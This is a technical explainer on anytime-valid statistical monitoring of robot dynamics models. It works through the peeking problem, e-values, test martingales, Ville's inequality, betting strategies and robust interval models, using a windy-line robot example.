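# Anytime-valid monitoring of dynamics models with test martingales and conformal methods

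## The problem of checking a dynamics model at every step

A dynamics model gives the probability of each possible next state of a system from its history, its current state and the action just taken. Engineers write some models by hand and fit others to data. They can use a model to prove things about a controller before anyone switches it on, for instance that a robot will reach its target, or that it will go over a ledge in fewer than one run in five hundred. Such a proof may not hold for the real system if the model is wrong. Anytime-valid monitoring checks the model against the observed states and actions while the system runs. An operator can look at the result after every step and stop at any moment, and the chance of a false alarm still stays below a level the operator chose beforehand. The two main families of tools are test martingales, which track the wealth of an imaginary gambler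 betting against the model, and conformal methods, which compare a new prediction error with other errors.

### A robot on a windy line

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses an example small enough to work out by hand. A robot stands in one of a row of cells and chooses left or right at each step. It usually moves to the neighbouring cell it aimed for, but sometimes slips to the neighbour on the other side. A transition is the record of one step, made up of the cell, the action and the next cell. In the model, the intended move succeeds with probability 0.75 in either direction and from any cell. In the real system, wind shifts 0.2 of the probability to the right-hand neighbour, so a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.95 and a move to the left with probability 0.55.

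Now suppose the line has 13 cells, with a drop at cell 13 and safety at cell 1, and the robot starts in the middle and always chooses left. Both ends are six cells away, so the probability that it reaches the drop first is $1/(1+r^6)$, where $r$ is the probability of a step left divided by the probability of a step right. Under the model, $r = 3$ and the risk is 1 in 730, or 0.14%. In the wind, $r = 0.55/0.45$ and the risk is 23%. The proof of the 0.14% figure is correct, but it assumes there is no wind.

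Making the model more cautious helps only up to a point. Engineers know that a model learned from limited data is slightly inaccurate, so they often replace it with a robust model, which allows a set of next-state distributions instead of one. Kurečka and colleagues let the success probability lie anywhere between 0.65 and 0.85. In the worst case within that range, the calculated risk of the drop is 2.4%, about a tenth of the real figure, because neither 0.95 nor 0.55 lies inside the range. A robust model therefore still has to be compared with the observed transitions.

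### The error of repeated looking

A monitor collects evidence against a statement called its *null hypothesis*. For the robot, this could be "every move slips with probability 0.25, whatever happened before". A *false alarm* is an alarm when the null hypothesis is true, such as when the air is still but a run of bad luck looks like wind. *Power* is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is false, such as when there is wind, and it depends on how far the hypothesis is from the truth. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) gives a coin example. A test of fairness with 280 tosses and a 5% false-alarm rate has 95% power against a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, but only about 50% power against one that lands heads 55% of the time.

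A textbook test for the robot would go as follows. Fix a number of steps $n$, count the slips $S_n$, and compute

$$z_n = \frac{S_n - 0.25\,n}{\sqrt{0.1875\,n}},$$

the distance between the observed and the expected count in standard errors. Raise an alarm if $z_n$ lies beyond 1.96 in either direction. For a reasonably large $n$ that the operator fixed in advance, this happens about 5% of the time in still air.

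But an operator watching a robot has no reason to fix $n$. The natural thing is to recompute $z_n$ after every step and sound the alarm the first time it passes 1.96, and then the 5% no longer applies, since every look is another opportunity for bad luck to cross the line. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace the complaint back to 1940, when William Feller noticed the practice in research on extra-sensory perception. Francis Anscombe later called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". How much harm it does at realistic sample sizes took longer to establish. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe could still write that nobody was able to give the probability of a significant result within the first 50 tests, and they set about computing such probabilities for binomial, normal and exponential data. Pocock (1978), in *Size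 of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, printed figures for a 5% test on normally distributed data with equally spaced looks:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) also reports this inflation in a simulation of 20,000 school trials with no true effect. With 100 looks between the 10th and the 1,000th pupil per group, 37.6% of the trials produced a false positive. These figures apply to particular schedules, since the inflation depends on the number and spacing of the looks. It also depends on the kind of data. For yes/no outcomes such as slips, *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives only 5.5% after 10 looks and 22.7% after 100. This is at least partly because a handful of yes/no outcomes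 cannot reach the 5% level, however lopsided they are, so false positives start later. For example, five heads in five tosses of a fair coin has a two-sided p-value of 6.25%.

Ten looks at growing data give a false alarm 19% of the time, whereas ten independent 5% tests would give one about 40% of the time, as Valentin (2026) calculates in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*. The rate is lower because successive looks are far from independent, since each one counts all the earlier observations again. Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017), in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, make the same point about patients in a trial. This overlap slows the rise in false alarms but does not stop it. By Pocock's figures, 22% of the runs with no false alarm after 10 looks have one by the 100th, and 25% of those with none after 100 have one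 by the 1,000th. A robot that makes ten decisions a second reaches 1,000 looks in under two minutes.

The 100% in the last row follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. In still air, the highest peaks of $z_n$ grow like $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$. This growth is extremely slow but without bound, so $z_n$ eventually passes any fixed threshold. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who thought the objection more theoretical than practical because one would have to sample for billions of years to be reasonably sure of a 3-standard-error result. He was right about certainty at strict thresholds, but at 1.96 standard errors the problem arises within the first hundred looks.

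The false-positive rate can stay too high even when the user is more careful about when to stop. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulated a user who rejects only when the p-value is below 0.05 and the sample is as large as a sample-size calculator requires for the effect observed so far. With 10,000 observations, this user's false-positive rate was still more than twice the nominal 5%.

Clinical trials address this problem by using a stricter significance level at each look at the data. Pocock calculated that testing at the 1.06% level at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The investigators must fix the number of looks in advance, which is feasible for a trial committee that meets twice a year but not for a monitor that must run for as long as the robot does.

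### Information, stopping and order

Two terms make "deciding as you go" precise. A *filtration* is the information available so far, which only grows over time. After step 40, it includes the robot's cells and actions up to then, but nothing about the gust that will hit the robot in step 41. A monitor that keeps the record of slips but discards the cells has a coarser filtration, which affects what it can detect.

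A *stopping time* is a rule that settles, from the information available so far, whether to stop now. "Stop at the third slip" qualifies. "Stop one step before the robot goes over the ledge" does not, useful as it would be. The peeking operator also follows a stopping time, $\tau$, the first step at which $z_n$ passes 1.96, and this is where Ramdas and Wang locate the fault in the procedure. Writing $p_n$ for the p-value after $n$ steps, $\mathbb{P}(p_n \le 0.05) \le 0.05$ holds for every fixed $n$ and fails for the random $n = \tau$. A monitor of unlimited duration needs a guarantee about the alarm time itself,

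$$\mathbb{P}(\tau < \infty) \le \alpha \quad \text{whenever the null hypothesis is true,}$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm probability that the operator will tolerate over the whole run. E-values and Ville's inequality make such a guarantee possible.

The other three terms describe how the entries of a record are related. Observations are *independent* when knowing some of them leaves the probabilities of the rest unchanged. Under the model, for example, a slip at step 5 does not change the probability of a slip at step 6. The robot's positions are far from independent, since each is next to the one before.

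A sequence is *exchangeable* when it has the same joint distribution in every order, so that slip, hit, hit is as likely as hit, hit, slip. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, and some dependent sequences are too. For example, suppose the wind keeps one strength all day but differs from day to day. An early slip then makes later slips more likely, but within the day, every order of the same slips and hits is still equally likely. The robot's positions are not exchangeable either, because it can pass through cells 4, 5, 6 in that order but not 4, 6, 5.

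The *Markov property* holds when the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. How the robot got to cell 7 then makes no difference to where it goes next. A battery that drains over the day and weakens the motors would break the property, unless the state includes the battery's charge. Not every monitor needs the property. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) assumes a Markov process, while Kurečka and colleagues make no such assumption about the environment or the model.

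### Four different questions

"Is the model still right?" can mean any of four questions, and the monitors in the literature do not all address the same one.

1. *Do the transitions follow the model?* The null hypothesis here covers the whole distribution of the next state, after every history. Kurečka and colleagues test this.

2. *Does a safety condition derived from the model still hold?* Giacobbe and colleagues consider a robot on its way up a hill. Each step takes it 0.01 towards the target or, with probability 1/4, the same distance back, so the remaining distance shrinks by 0.005 per step on average, and this expected decrease is what proves that the robot arrives. If a steep stretch makes slipping more likely, the condition fails there. The robot may be fine all the same: with an extra 0.1 of slip probability at the steepest point it still gains 0.003 per step. What has lapsed is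 the proof.

3. *Are the prediction errors exchangeable?* This compares errors with one another and ignores what the model promised, so a model that is wrong in the same way from the first step to the last can pass. It is also a separate premise, which can fail, as Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, found, on data with no drift in them at all.

4. *Do prediction sets miss too often?* A 75% prediction set should contain the next state three times out of four. Valentin's example is a robot that estimates its distance from a cliff edge. If its intervals are too narrow it may drive over, and if they are too wide it merely keeps further back, which is why a safety check may want to count only the excess misses.

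The windy line shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the robot chooses its direction by a fair coin flip at every step, as in one of the experiments by Kurečka and colleagues. The transitions do not follow the model, because moves to the right slip 5% of the time and moves to the left 45%, while the model has 25% for both. Suppose also that the safety condition is that the robot should not drift towards the ledge on average. Under the model, the condition holds away from the ends of the line. In the wind, the robot drifts an average of 0.4 cells to the right per step, towards the ledge, so the condition fails too.

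Half the moves slip 5% of the time and half slip 45% of the time, so the overall slip rate is 25%, exactly as the model predicts. A prediction set that contains only the cell the robot aimed for therefore misses one time in four, the rate the model implies. Because the coin flips are independent and the wind is the same in every cell, the slips are independent and equally likely on every move, which makes them exchangeable. A monitor that pools the slips over both actions cannot detect the model's error, however long it runs. Kurečka and colleagues point out that monitors can miss such errors when they score each outcome only by the probability the model gave it, and their experiments confirm this. Keeping separate counts for left and right would reveal the wind quickly.

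The answers also depend on what the controller does. If the same robot in the same wind chooses left nine times out of ten, the overall slip rate climbs to 41% and the prediction sets miss far too often. If the wind reverses and blows left, a robot that always goes left slips only 5% of the time, and its risk of reaching the drop before safety falls to about one in 47 million. The model is still as wrong as before, so an alarm from a test of the transitions would be correct, but it would be of little use to an operator who cares only about the risk of reaching the drop.

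## E-values, test martingales and why peeking is safe

Suppose a ticket on the robot's next move to the left costs one unit and pays 1.8 units if the robot slips and 0.733 units if it does not. Under the model, where the slip probability is 0.25, the ticket returns $0.25 \times 1.8 + 0.75 \times 0.733 = 1$ unit on average, so someone who believes the model should consider one unit a fair price to sell it for. In the wind, the robot slips on 45% of its moves to the left, and the same ticket returns 1.21 units on average.

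The payoff is an example of an *e-value*: a nonnegative statistic $E$ whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. A large e-value is evidence against the null because, by Markov's inequality, $E$ reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20 if the null is true. Statisticians have long used likelihood ratios, which have this property, but the name "e-value" dates only from 2020, when, as Ramdas and Wang recall, five researchers who had been using different terms agreed on it.

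By Markov's inequality, $1/E$ is also a valid p-value, but the reciprocal of a p-value is generally not an e-value. Ramdas and Wang compare this reciprocal to the payoff of the best bet in a family, chosen after the result is known.

### Reinvesting the winnings

Suppose the operator starts with one unit and puts everything into a new ticket at each step. After $t$ steps the wealth is

$$M_t = E_1 \times E_2 \times \dots \times E_t .$$

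A slip, a clean move and two more slips would give $1.8 \times 0.733 \times 1.8 \times 1.8 \approx 4.3$. The steps do not have to be independent. It is enough that each factor is an e-value given everything that came before it, $\mathbb{E}[E_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] \le 1$, where $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ is the information available just before the next state arrives, including the action. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[M_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] = M_{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}[E_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] \le M_{t-1}.$$

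The operator may therefore use the whole record, including the wealth, to choose each ticket, and the controller may use it to choose each action. The only restriction is that the operator must fix the ticket's terms before seeing the next state.

A *test supermartingale* is a nonnegative running statistic that starts at 1 and satisfies this last inequality under every distribution in the null hypothesis. If equality always holds, it is a *test martingale*. The wealth from the tickets above is a test martingale because the tickets are exactly fair under the model. With a 1% commission on every purchase, the wealth would be only a test supermartingale.

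An *e-process* is a nonnegative running statistic whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every distribution in the null hypothesis. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but some e-processes are not supermartingales, which matters when the null hypothesis contains several distributions. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin has either a 20% or an 80% chance of heads on every toss. A gambler who thinks the coin is fair plays a separate game against each version, starting each with a wealth of 1, and reports the lower of the two wealths. Against the 20% version, heads multiplies the wealth by $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ and tails by $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. Against the 80% version, these multipliers are swapped. After one head, the lower wealth is 0.625. If the coin is the 20% version, the next toss has an 80% chance of being tails, which would bring both wealths to 1.56.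 The expected lower wealth after the second toss is therefore 1.33, which is more than 0.625, so this e-process is not a supermartingale.

The reported figure has gone up in expectation even though the hypothesis is true, so it is not a supermartingale. But it never exceeds the wealth in the game against the true version of the coin. That wealth is a test martingale, so the reported figure's expected value is still at most 1 whenever the gambler stops. Ramdas and colleagues note that for some very large null hypotheses, such as exchangeability, no test supermartingale based on the full record can ever grow, but useful e-processes exist.

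### Ville's inequality

The guarantee for a monitor that looks after every step goes back to Jean Ville's work of 1939. If $M_t$ is a test supermartingale or an e-process, then under the null hypothesis

$$\mathbb{P}\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha .$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, the operator sounds the alarm when the wealth first reaches 20. The chance that this ever happens while the model is right is at most 5%.

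To prove it, let $\tau$ be the first step at which the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, and let the gambler stop betting there, so that the wealth stays where it is. Not betting is the same as buying a ticket that costs 1 and always pays 1, which is fair. The stopped wealth is therefore still a test supermartingale, and its expected value after any number of steps $n$ is at most 1. In every run that has crossed the threshold by step $n$, the stopped wealth is at least $1/\alpha$, and in the other runs it is at least 0. Hence

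$$1 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[M_{\min(\tau,n)}\right] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{P}(\tau \le n).$$

So $\mathbb{P}(\tau \le n) \le \alpha$ for every $n$, and letting $n$ grow gives $\mathbb{P}(\tau < \infty) \le \alpha$. For an e-process, the first inequality is part of the definition.

The proof requires the gambler's wealth to stay nonnegative, so the gambler cannot borrow. Someone who doubles the stake after every loss on a fair coin is sure to end up one unit ahead eventually, but only with unlimited credit.

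In an example from Ramdas and Wang, a scientist receives a record of eight coin tosses (heads, heads, tails, then five heads) without being told why the tossing stopped. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value for a fair coin is 0.035. If the plan was to stop at five heads in a row, it is 0.078. A gambler who had bet on a 75% chance of heads would have a wealth of 8.5 in either case. The reason for stopping does not affect the gambler's wealth, provided the record is complete from the start.

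Ville's inequality only limits false alarms, so a test's power depends on the choice of bets. For example, a gambler who never bets has a wealth of 1 forever, which is a valid test martingale but will never detect anything.

The probability that the model is wrong depends on a prior probability as well as the wealth, so a wealth of 20 does not mean that this probability is 95%. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 deployed models are wrong, that the monitor detects all 10, and that false alarms occur at the full 5% rate. About 50 of the 990 correct models will then trigger false alarms, so five in six alarms will be false. When the null hypothesis is a single distribution and the wealth is a likelihood ratio, the wealth multiplies the prior odds, as a Bayes factor does. Ramdas and colleagues warn that this generally does not hold when the null hypothesis contains several distributions.

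The 5% limit on false alarms also applies to one continuous run of betting. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks a condition in the safety proof of a controlled system by multiplying one-step e-values and raising an alarm when the product reaches $1/\alpha$. The method restarts the wealth at 1 in every episode, so the guarantee applies to each episode separately. Over 100 episodes at $\alpha = 5\%$, the monitor could still raise five false alarms on average even if the proof is correct.

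### How fast the wealth grows

Since the wealth is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and over a long run what counts is the average of $\ln E$. The *growth rate* of a bet is the expected value of $\ln E$ when the null hypothesis is false and the data follow some other distribution. For the ticket on moves to the left, the growth rate in the wind is

$$0.45 \ln 1.8 + 0.55 \ln 0.733 \approx 0.094$$

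per step, and the log-wealth needs about 32 steps to reach $\ln 20 \approx 3$. If the steps are independent and identically distributed and the growth rate is positive, the law of large numbers ensures that the wealth eventually passes any threshold. If it is negative, the wealth goes to zero, and the alarm comes early by luck or not at all.

A positive expected profit does not guarantee positive growth. Suppose a ticket pays 4 units on a slip and nothing otherwise. It is fair under the model, and in the wind it returns 1.8 units on average, compared with 1.21 for the first ticket. A gambler who keeps reinvesting everything in it has an expected wealth of 357 after ten steps, but all of that comes from the one run in 3,000 with ten slips in a row. In every other run the gambler is bankrupt. A single clean move reduces the wealth to zero for good, so it passes 20 only if the first three moves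 are all slips, which happens 9% of the time. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm".

The remedy is to stake only a fraction $\lambda$ of the wealth on the ticket. A slip then multiplies the wealth by $1 + 3\lambda$ and a clean move by $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.6$ the expected multiplier is 1.48 per step, but the growth rate is −0.04, so the gambler is ruined in the long run. Growth is positive for fractions below about 0.55 and highest at $\lambda = 0.267$, where the two multipliers are 1.8 and 0.733, the same as for the ticket at the start of the section.

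Those numbers are the likelihood ratio: $0.45/0.25 = 1.8$ and $0.55/0.75 = 0.733$. The likelihood ratio gives the fastest growth for any known alternative, by a short argument. Let $p$ be the distribution of the next state under the model and $q$ the real one. If a ticket $E$ has an expected payoff of exactly 1 under $p$, then $s = E\,p$ is itself a probability distribution, so $E = s/p$. In other words, to choose a ticket is to choose an alternative $s$ to bet on. Its growth rate is

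$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln \frac{s}{p}\right] = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln \frac{q}{p}\right] - \mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln \frac{q}{s}\right].$$

The last term cannot be negative, because $\ln x \le x - 1$ gives $\mathbb{E}_q[\ln(s/q)] \le \mathbb{E}_q[s/q] - 1 \le 0$. It is zero only when $s = q$. A ticket with an expected payoff below 1 does worse than the same ticket scaled up. The maximum, $\mathbb{E}_q[\ln(q/p)]$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $p$, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. No valid bet can grow faster than this, so it limits how quickly anyone can expose a given error in the model.

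### A constant shift in the prediction errors

Many dynamics models predict a number, such as a position, together with a standard deviation. Dividing each prediction error by that standard deviation gives errors $X_1, X_2, \dots$ that should be independent draws from $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that a worn wheel shifts them all by half a standard deviation, so that they really follow $N(0.5, 1)$. The likelihood ratio for one error is $\exp(0.5X - 0.125)$, and with $S_t = X_1 + \dots + X_t$,

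$$\ln M_t = 0.5\,S_t - 0.125\,t .$$

When the model is correct, the log-wealth falls by an average of 0.125 per step. With the worn wheel, it rises by an average of $0.25 - 0.125 = 0.125$ per step and reaches $\ln 20$ after about 24 steps.

Individual runs vary a lot around this figure, with a standard deviation of about 20 steps. The average time to the alarm is nearer 26 or 27 steps because the wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. These jumps also lower the actual false-alarm probability to about 3.7%, below the 5% that Ville's inequality allows.

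Checking at every step reduces statistical power. A one-sided 5% test on exactly 24 errors would detect the shift 79% of the time, while the running monitor raises its alarm by step 24 in just under 60% of runs. Unlike the fixed test, the monitor can continue after step 24.

The operator will rarely know that the shift is 0.5. If the bet is on a shift of $\theta$ and the real shift is $\mu$, the growth rate is

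$$\theta\mu - \frac{\theta^2}{2} = \frac{\mu^2}{2} - \frac{(\theta - \mu)^2}{2}.$$

For a real shift of 0.5, this gives:

| Shift bet on | Growth per step | Steps to reach $\ln 20$ at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 0.094 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 0.094 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 0 | infinite on average |
| 1.5 | −0.375 | no alarm at all in at least 63% of runs |

If the gambler bets on too small a shift in the right direction, their wealth still grows, but more slowly. A bet on more than twice the real shift loses money, even though the model is wrong and the gambler picked the right direction. If the real shift is negative, every bet in the table loses money.

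### When the alternative is unknown

One solution is to divide the starting capital among several alternatives and let each share grow or shrink separately. The total is an average of test martingales, so it is a test martingale too. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) uses the same fact to combine bets on conformal p-values. With half the capital on a shift of +0.5 and half on −0.5, the winning half has to grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold. This adds $\ln 2$ to the target for the log capital, or between five and six steps. Splitting the capital equally over $K$ alternatives raises the log target by at most $\ln K$.

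The capital can also cover a continuous range of shifts. If the gambler spreads it over all values of $\theta$ in proportion to the $N(0,1)$ density, the total wealth is

$$M_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{t+1}}\,\exp\left(\frac{S_t^2}{2(t+1)}\right).$$

For a real shift of 0.5, the expected log-wealth now reaches $\ln 20$ after about 36 steps instead of 24, but the same bet works for a shift of any size in either direction.

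The other solution, the *plug-in* method, is to estimate the alternative along the way. At step $i$, the gambler bets on a shift $\theta_i$ estimated from the earlier errors, for instance as their average. Ramdas and Wang give the expected squared error of that average as $1/(i-1)$, so by the formula above, the bet at step $i$ loses $\tfrac{1}{2(i-1)}$ of growth compared with a bet on the real shift. Over $t$ steps, the total loss is about $\tfrac12 \ln t$. In the example, the plug-in gambler's log-wealth reaches $\ln 20$ after about 42 steps.

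The mixture over a continuous range also loses about $\tfrac12 \ln t$ of log-wealth, apart from a constant. This loss grows slowly, so it matters mostly at the beginning. After 1,000 steps it is about 3.5, while a bettor who knew the shift would have a log-wealth of 125. Ramdas and Wang simulated 500 errors with a real shift of 0.3, and both the mixture and the plug-in bets ended up growing at the same rate as the bet on 0.3. A fixed bet on 0.1 kept falling further behind. However, each additional unknown parameter typically adds another $\tfrac12 \ln t$ to the loss, and a dynamics model may be wrong in a great many ways.

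Plug-in bets must use only earlier data. Choosing the best $\theta$ after seeing $X_i$ would give a payoff of $\exp(X_i^2/2)$, which has infinite expected value under the model. A naive estimate from earlier data can still bankrupt the gambler. If the robot makes its first five moves without a slip, the observed slip frequency is zero, and a gambler who uses this as the slip probability stakes everything on a sixth clean move. Ramdas and colleagues recommend smoothing the estimate, for example by adding half a slip and half a clean move to the counts.

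### Wald's test and confidence sequences

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, uses the same running likelihood ratio with two boundaries. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$ and accepts it when the ratio falls to $\beta$, where $\beta$ is the chance of a missed detection that the user will tolerate. Ville's inequality bounds the probability of both errors, because the inverse of the ratio is a test martingale if the alternative is true.

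Ramdas and Wang compare Wald's test with the 280-toss coin test described earlier. For the same 5% error rates, Wald's test stops after an average of about 138 tosses when the coin is fair, 139 when it lands heads 60% of the time, and 76 when it lands heads 65% of the time. The fixed test rejects at 154 heads, where the likelihood ratio is 0.96 and the data are slightly *more* probable for a fair coin than for one that lands heads 60% of the time. Wald's test rejects only when the ratio reaches 20, but it takes about half as many tosses on average because it can stop as soon as there is enough evidence.

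Wald's test ends by accepting one of two hypotheses, at boundaries chosen in advance. Accepting the model and switching off is of little use in monitoring, because conditions such as wind may change later. Removing the lower boundary, where the test accepts the model, leaves a test that either raises an alarm or continues.

Test martingales also answer the question of how large the shift is. For every candidate shift $\theta$, run a bet against the hypothesis that the errors follow $N(\theta, 1)$, and keep the candidates against which the wealth has not reached $1/\alpha$. The real shift is one of the candidates, and by Ville's inequality the bet against it ever succeeds with probability at most $\alpha$. The surviving sets therefore contain the real shift at *all* steps at once with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. Such a series of sets is a *confidence sequence*. With the normal mixture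 from above, the set at step $t$ is the interval

$$\frac{S_t}{t} \;\pm\; \frac{1}{t}\sqrt{(t+1)\left(2\ln\tfrac{1}{\alpha} + \ln(t+1)\right)}.$$

For $\alpha = 5\%$, this is ±0.33 after 100 steps and ±0.039 after 10,000. The usual 95% intervals, which are valid only at a single step fixed in advance, are ±0.20 and ±0.020. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the interval excludes zero, and the interval then also shows how large the error may be.

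The same approach works for unknown transition probabilities. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) examines algorithms that sample a system, compute confidence intervals for its transition probabilities, derive bounds on the chance of reaching a goal, and repeat until the bounds are narrow enough. Most earlier algorithms used ordinary intervals at the full confidence level in every round. This is the peeking error, and it invalidates their proofs of correctness. One algorithm avoided it by dividing the permitted error probability among the rounds, which is valid but wasteful because it does not account for each round reusing the data of the previous ones. With confidence sequences and a search that updates its bounds while it samples, Kueffner and colleagues needed on average 50 times fewer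 samples than the previous best tools.

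## Testing observed transitions against the model

An operator can test the robot's transitions directly even though its positions are neither independent nor exchangeable, because each bet only has to be fair given the history. Once the history and the action are known, the model gives a probability for every possible next state, so the operator can always set payoffs that make a bet on the next state fair under the model. Ville's inequality then limits false alarms as before.

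Let $p(x \mid h)$ be the model's probability of the next state $x$ after the history $h$, which includes the current state and the action. Let $\hat q(x \mid h)$ be any rival distribution that the gambler fixes before seeing $x$. A ticket that pays $\hat q(x \mid h)/p(x \mid h)$ has an expected payoff under the model of

$$\sum_x p(x \mid h)\,\frac{\hat q(x \mid h)}{p(x \mid h)} = \sum_x \hat q(x \mid h) = 1,$$

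whatever the history was and whoever chose the action.

*Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains* (Fields, Javidi and Shekhar, 2025) uses this bet to test a fully known Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on the current one. The estimate $\hat q$ comes from the earlier transitions. For the robot's moves to the left, the add-½ rule described earlier starts the estimated slip probability at ½, so a slip on the first move multiplies the wealth by $0.5/0.25 = 2$. The estimate then rises to 0.75, and a clean move multiplies the wealth by $0.25/0.75 = 1/3$. That brings the estimate back to ½, and another slip doubles the wealth from 2/3 to 4/3. These early bets are crude, but a bad estimate only delays detection.

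The detection time depends on how wrong the model is in the states that the system actually visits. If $Q$ is the real chain, $P$ the model and $\rho_i$ the long-run share of time in state $i$, the relevant quantity is

$$D(Q, P) = \sum_i \rho_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot \mid i)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid i)\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Fields and colleagues prove that the expected time to the alarm is of order $\ln(1/(\alpha D))/D$, provided that the real system is a Markov chain with a stable long-run distribution and the estimates improve fast enough. In their simulations with five states, a test of fixed length needed well over 10,000 observations to be sure of catching the hardest errors, and it would have to use that many every time. The sequential test stopped much sooner when the error was large.

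The null hypothesis covers everything that affects the recorded transitions. A draining battery whose charge is not included in the state, a faulty position sensor, or a log that stores the commanded action instead of the executed one can make those transitions depart from the model. An alarm is correct in each case, but it does not identify the cause.

### Continuous states

The same argument works for a model that predicts a position or a temperature with a probability density. The sum becomes an integral, and the ratio of a rival density to the model's density again has an expected value of at most 1. If a network outputs only a best guess, computing this ratio requires an assumption about how its errors are distributed, and that assumption becomes part of the null hypothesis.

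For example, suppose a model's predictions are right on average but its standard deviation is too small, so that the standardised errors follow $N(0, 1.2^2)$ instead of $N(0, 1)$. Every bet on a shift of the mean loses money in the long run, because there is no shift. A bet on the wider distribution has a growth rate of

$$\frac{1.2^2 - 1}{2} - \ln 1.2 \approx 0.038$$

per step and reaches a wealth of 20 after about 80 steps.

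For a one-dimensional state, the monitor can also replace each observation with the probability the model assigned to smaller values. If the model is right, each of these probabilities is uniform between 0 and 1 given the history, even when the predictions change from step to step. Any nonnegative function that averages 1 over that interval is then a fair payoff for a bet against the model.

### A learned model is wrong in advance

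Kurečka and colleagues call monitoring a single learned model uninformative, because it is almost certain beforehand that the monitor should raise an alarm. Suppose engineers estimate the slip probability from $n$ moves and are off by one standard error, which is not unusual. The best possible bet against their estimate has a growth rate of about $1/(2n)$, so the wealth reaches the alarm threshold of 20 after about $2n \ln 20 \approx 6n$ moves. With 1,000 training moves, the estimate is off by 0.014 and the alarm is due after about 6,000 moves, or ten minutes for a robot making ten decisions a second.

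Small errors also add up over many dimensions. If a model of 100 independent sensor readings understates each standard deviation by 2%, the growth rates sum to 0.04, and the gambler needs about 75 steps to raise an alarm. The alarm is correct, but the error is too small to justify taking a robot out of service.

A robust model avoids this by allowing a set of next-state distributions. Engineers can build one from confidence intervals for the transition probabilities, such as those that Kueffner and colleagues compute. If there is a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ that every interval contains its true value, and the monitor then runs on new data, the chance of an alarm on an unchanged system is at most $\alpha + \delta$.

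A system is *consistent* with a robust model if its next-state distribution lies in the permitted set after every history. The distribution may vary from step to step and depend on the past. For example, if the model allows a move to succeed with probability 0.65 to 0.85, the slip probability can fluctuate with the wind or drift slowly without violating the model, as long as it stays between 0.15 and 0.35.

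### Fair bets against a set of distributions

Against a robust model, a ticket must be fair under every distribution in the permitted set $\mathcal U$:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[e] \le 1 \quad \text{for every } p \in \mathcal U.$$

Kurečka and colleagues give an example for moves to the right. The ticket pays 1.1 if the robot goes right and 0.4 if it slips. Its expected payoff is highest when the success probability is at the top of the interval, where it equals $0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995$. In the real wind, moves to the right succeed 95% of the time, and the growth rate is

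$$0.95 \ln 1.1 + 0.05 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.045.$$

If the robot always goes right, the wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

The best fair ticket pays $0.95/0.85 = 1.118$ if the move succeeds and $0.05/0.15 = 0.333$ if it slips. It has a growth rate of 0.051 and needs 59 steps, whereas the best ticket against the single model with a success probability of 0.75 needs only 21. For moves to the left, the interval raises the number of steps from 32 to 141, because the real slip probability of 45% is much closer to the permitted 35% than to 25%. Using an interval to ignore small errors therefore makes large errors slower to detect, since part of every large error is also permitted.

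A similar construction works for densities, although Kurečka and colleagues prove their results only for finitely many states. Suppose we allow the standardised errors to have any mean between −0.1 and 0.1. The payoff $\exp(\theta(X - 0.1) - \theta^2/2)$ with $\theta > 0$ has an expected value of exactly 1 when the mean is 0.1 and less than 1 when the mean is lower. If the real mean is 0.5, only the excess of 0.4 contributes to growth, so the best growth rate falls from 0.125 to 0.08 and the alarm takes 37 steps instead of 24.

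### Is betting enough?

A monitor can also work without bets, for example by counting slips or comparing the robot's route with past routes. Kurečka and colleagues prove that for every monitor whose false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha$, there is a betting monitor with the same guarantee that raises its alarm no later, on every history that the model allows. The theorem covers *polytopic* models, in which each permitted set is the convex hull of finitely many distributions. Interval models are an example.

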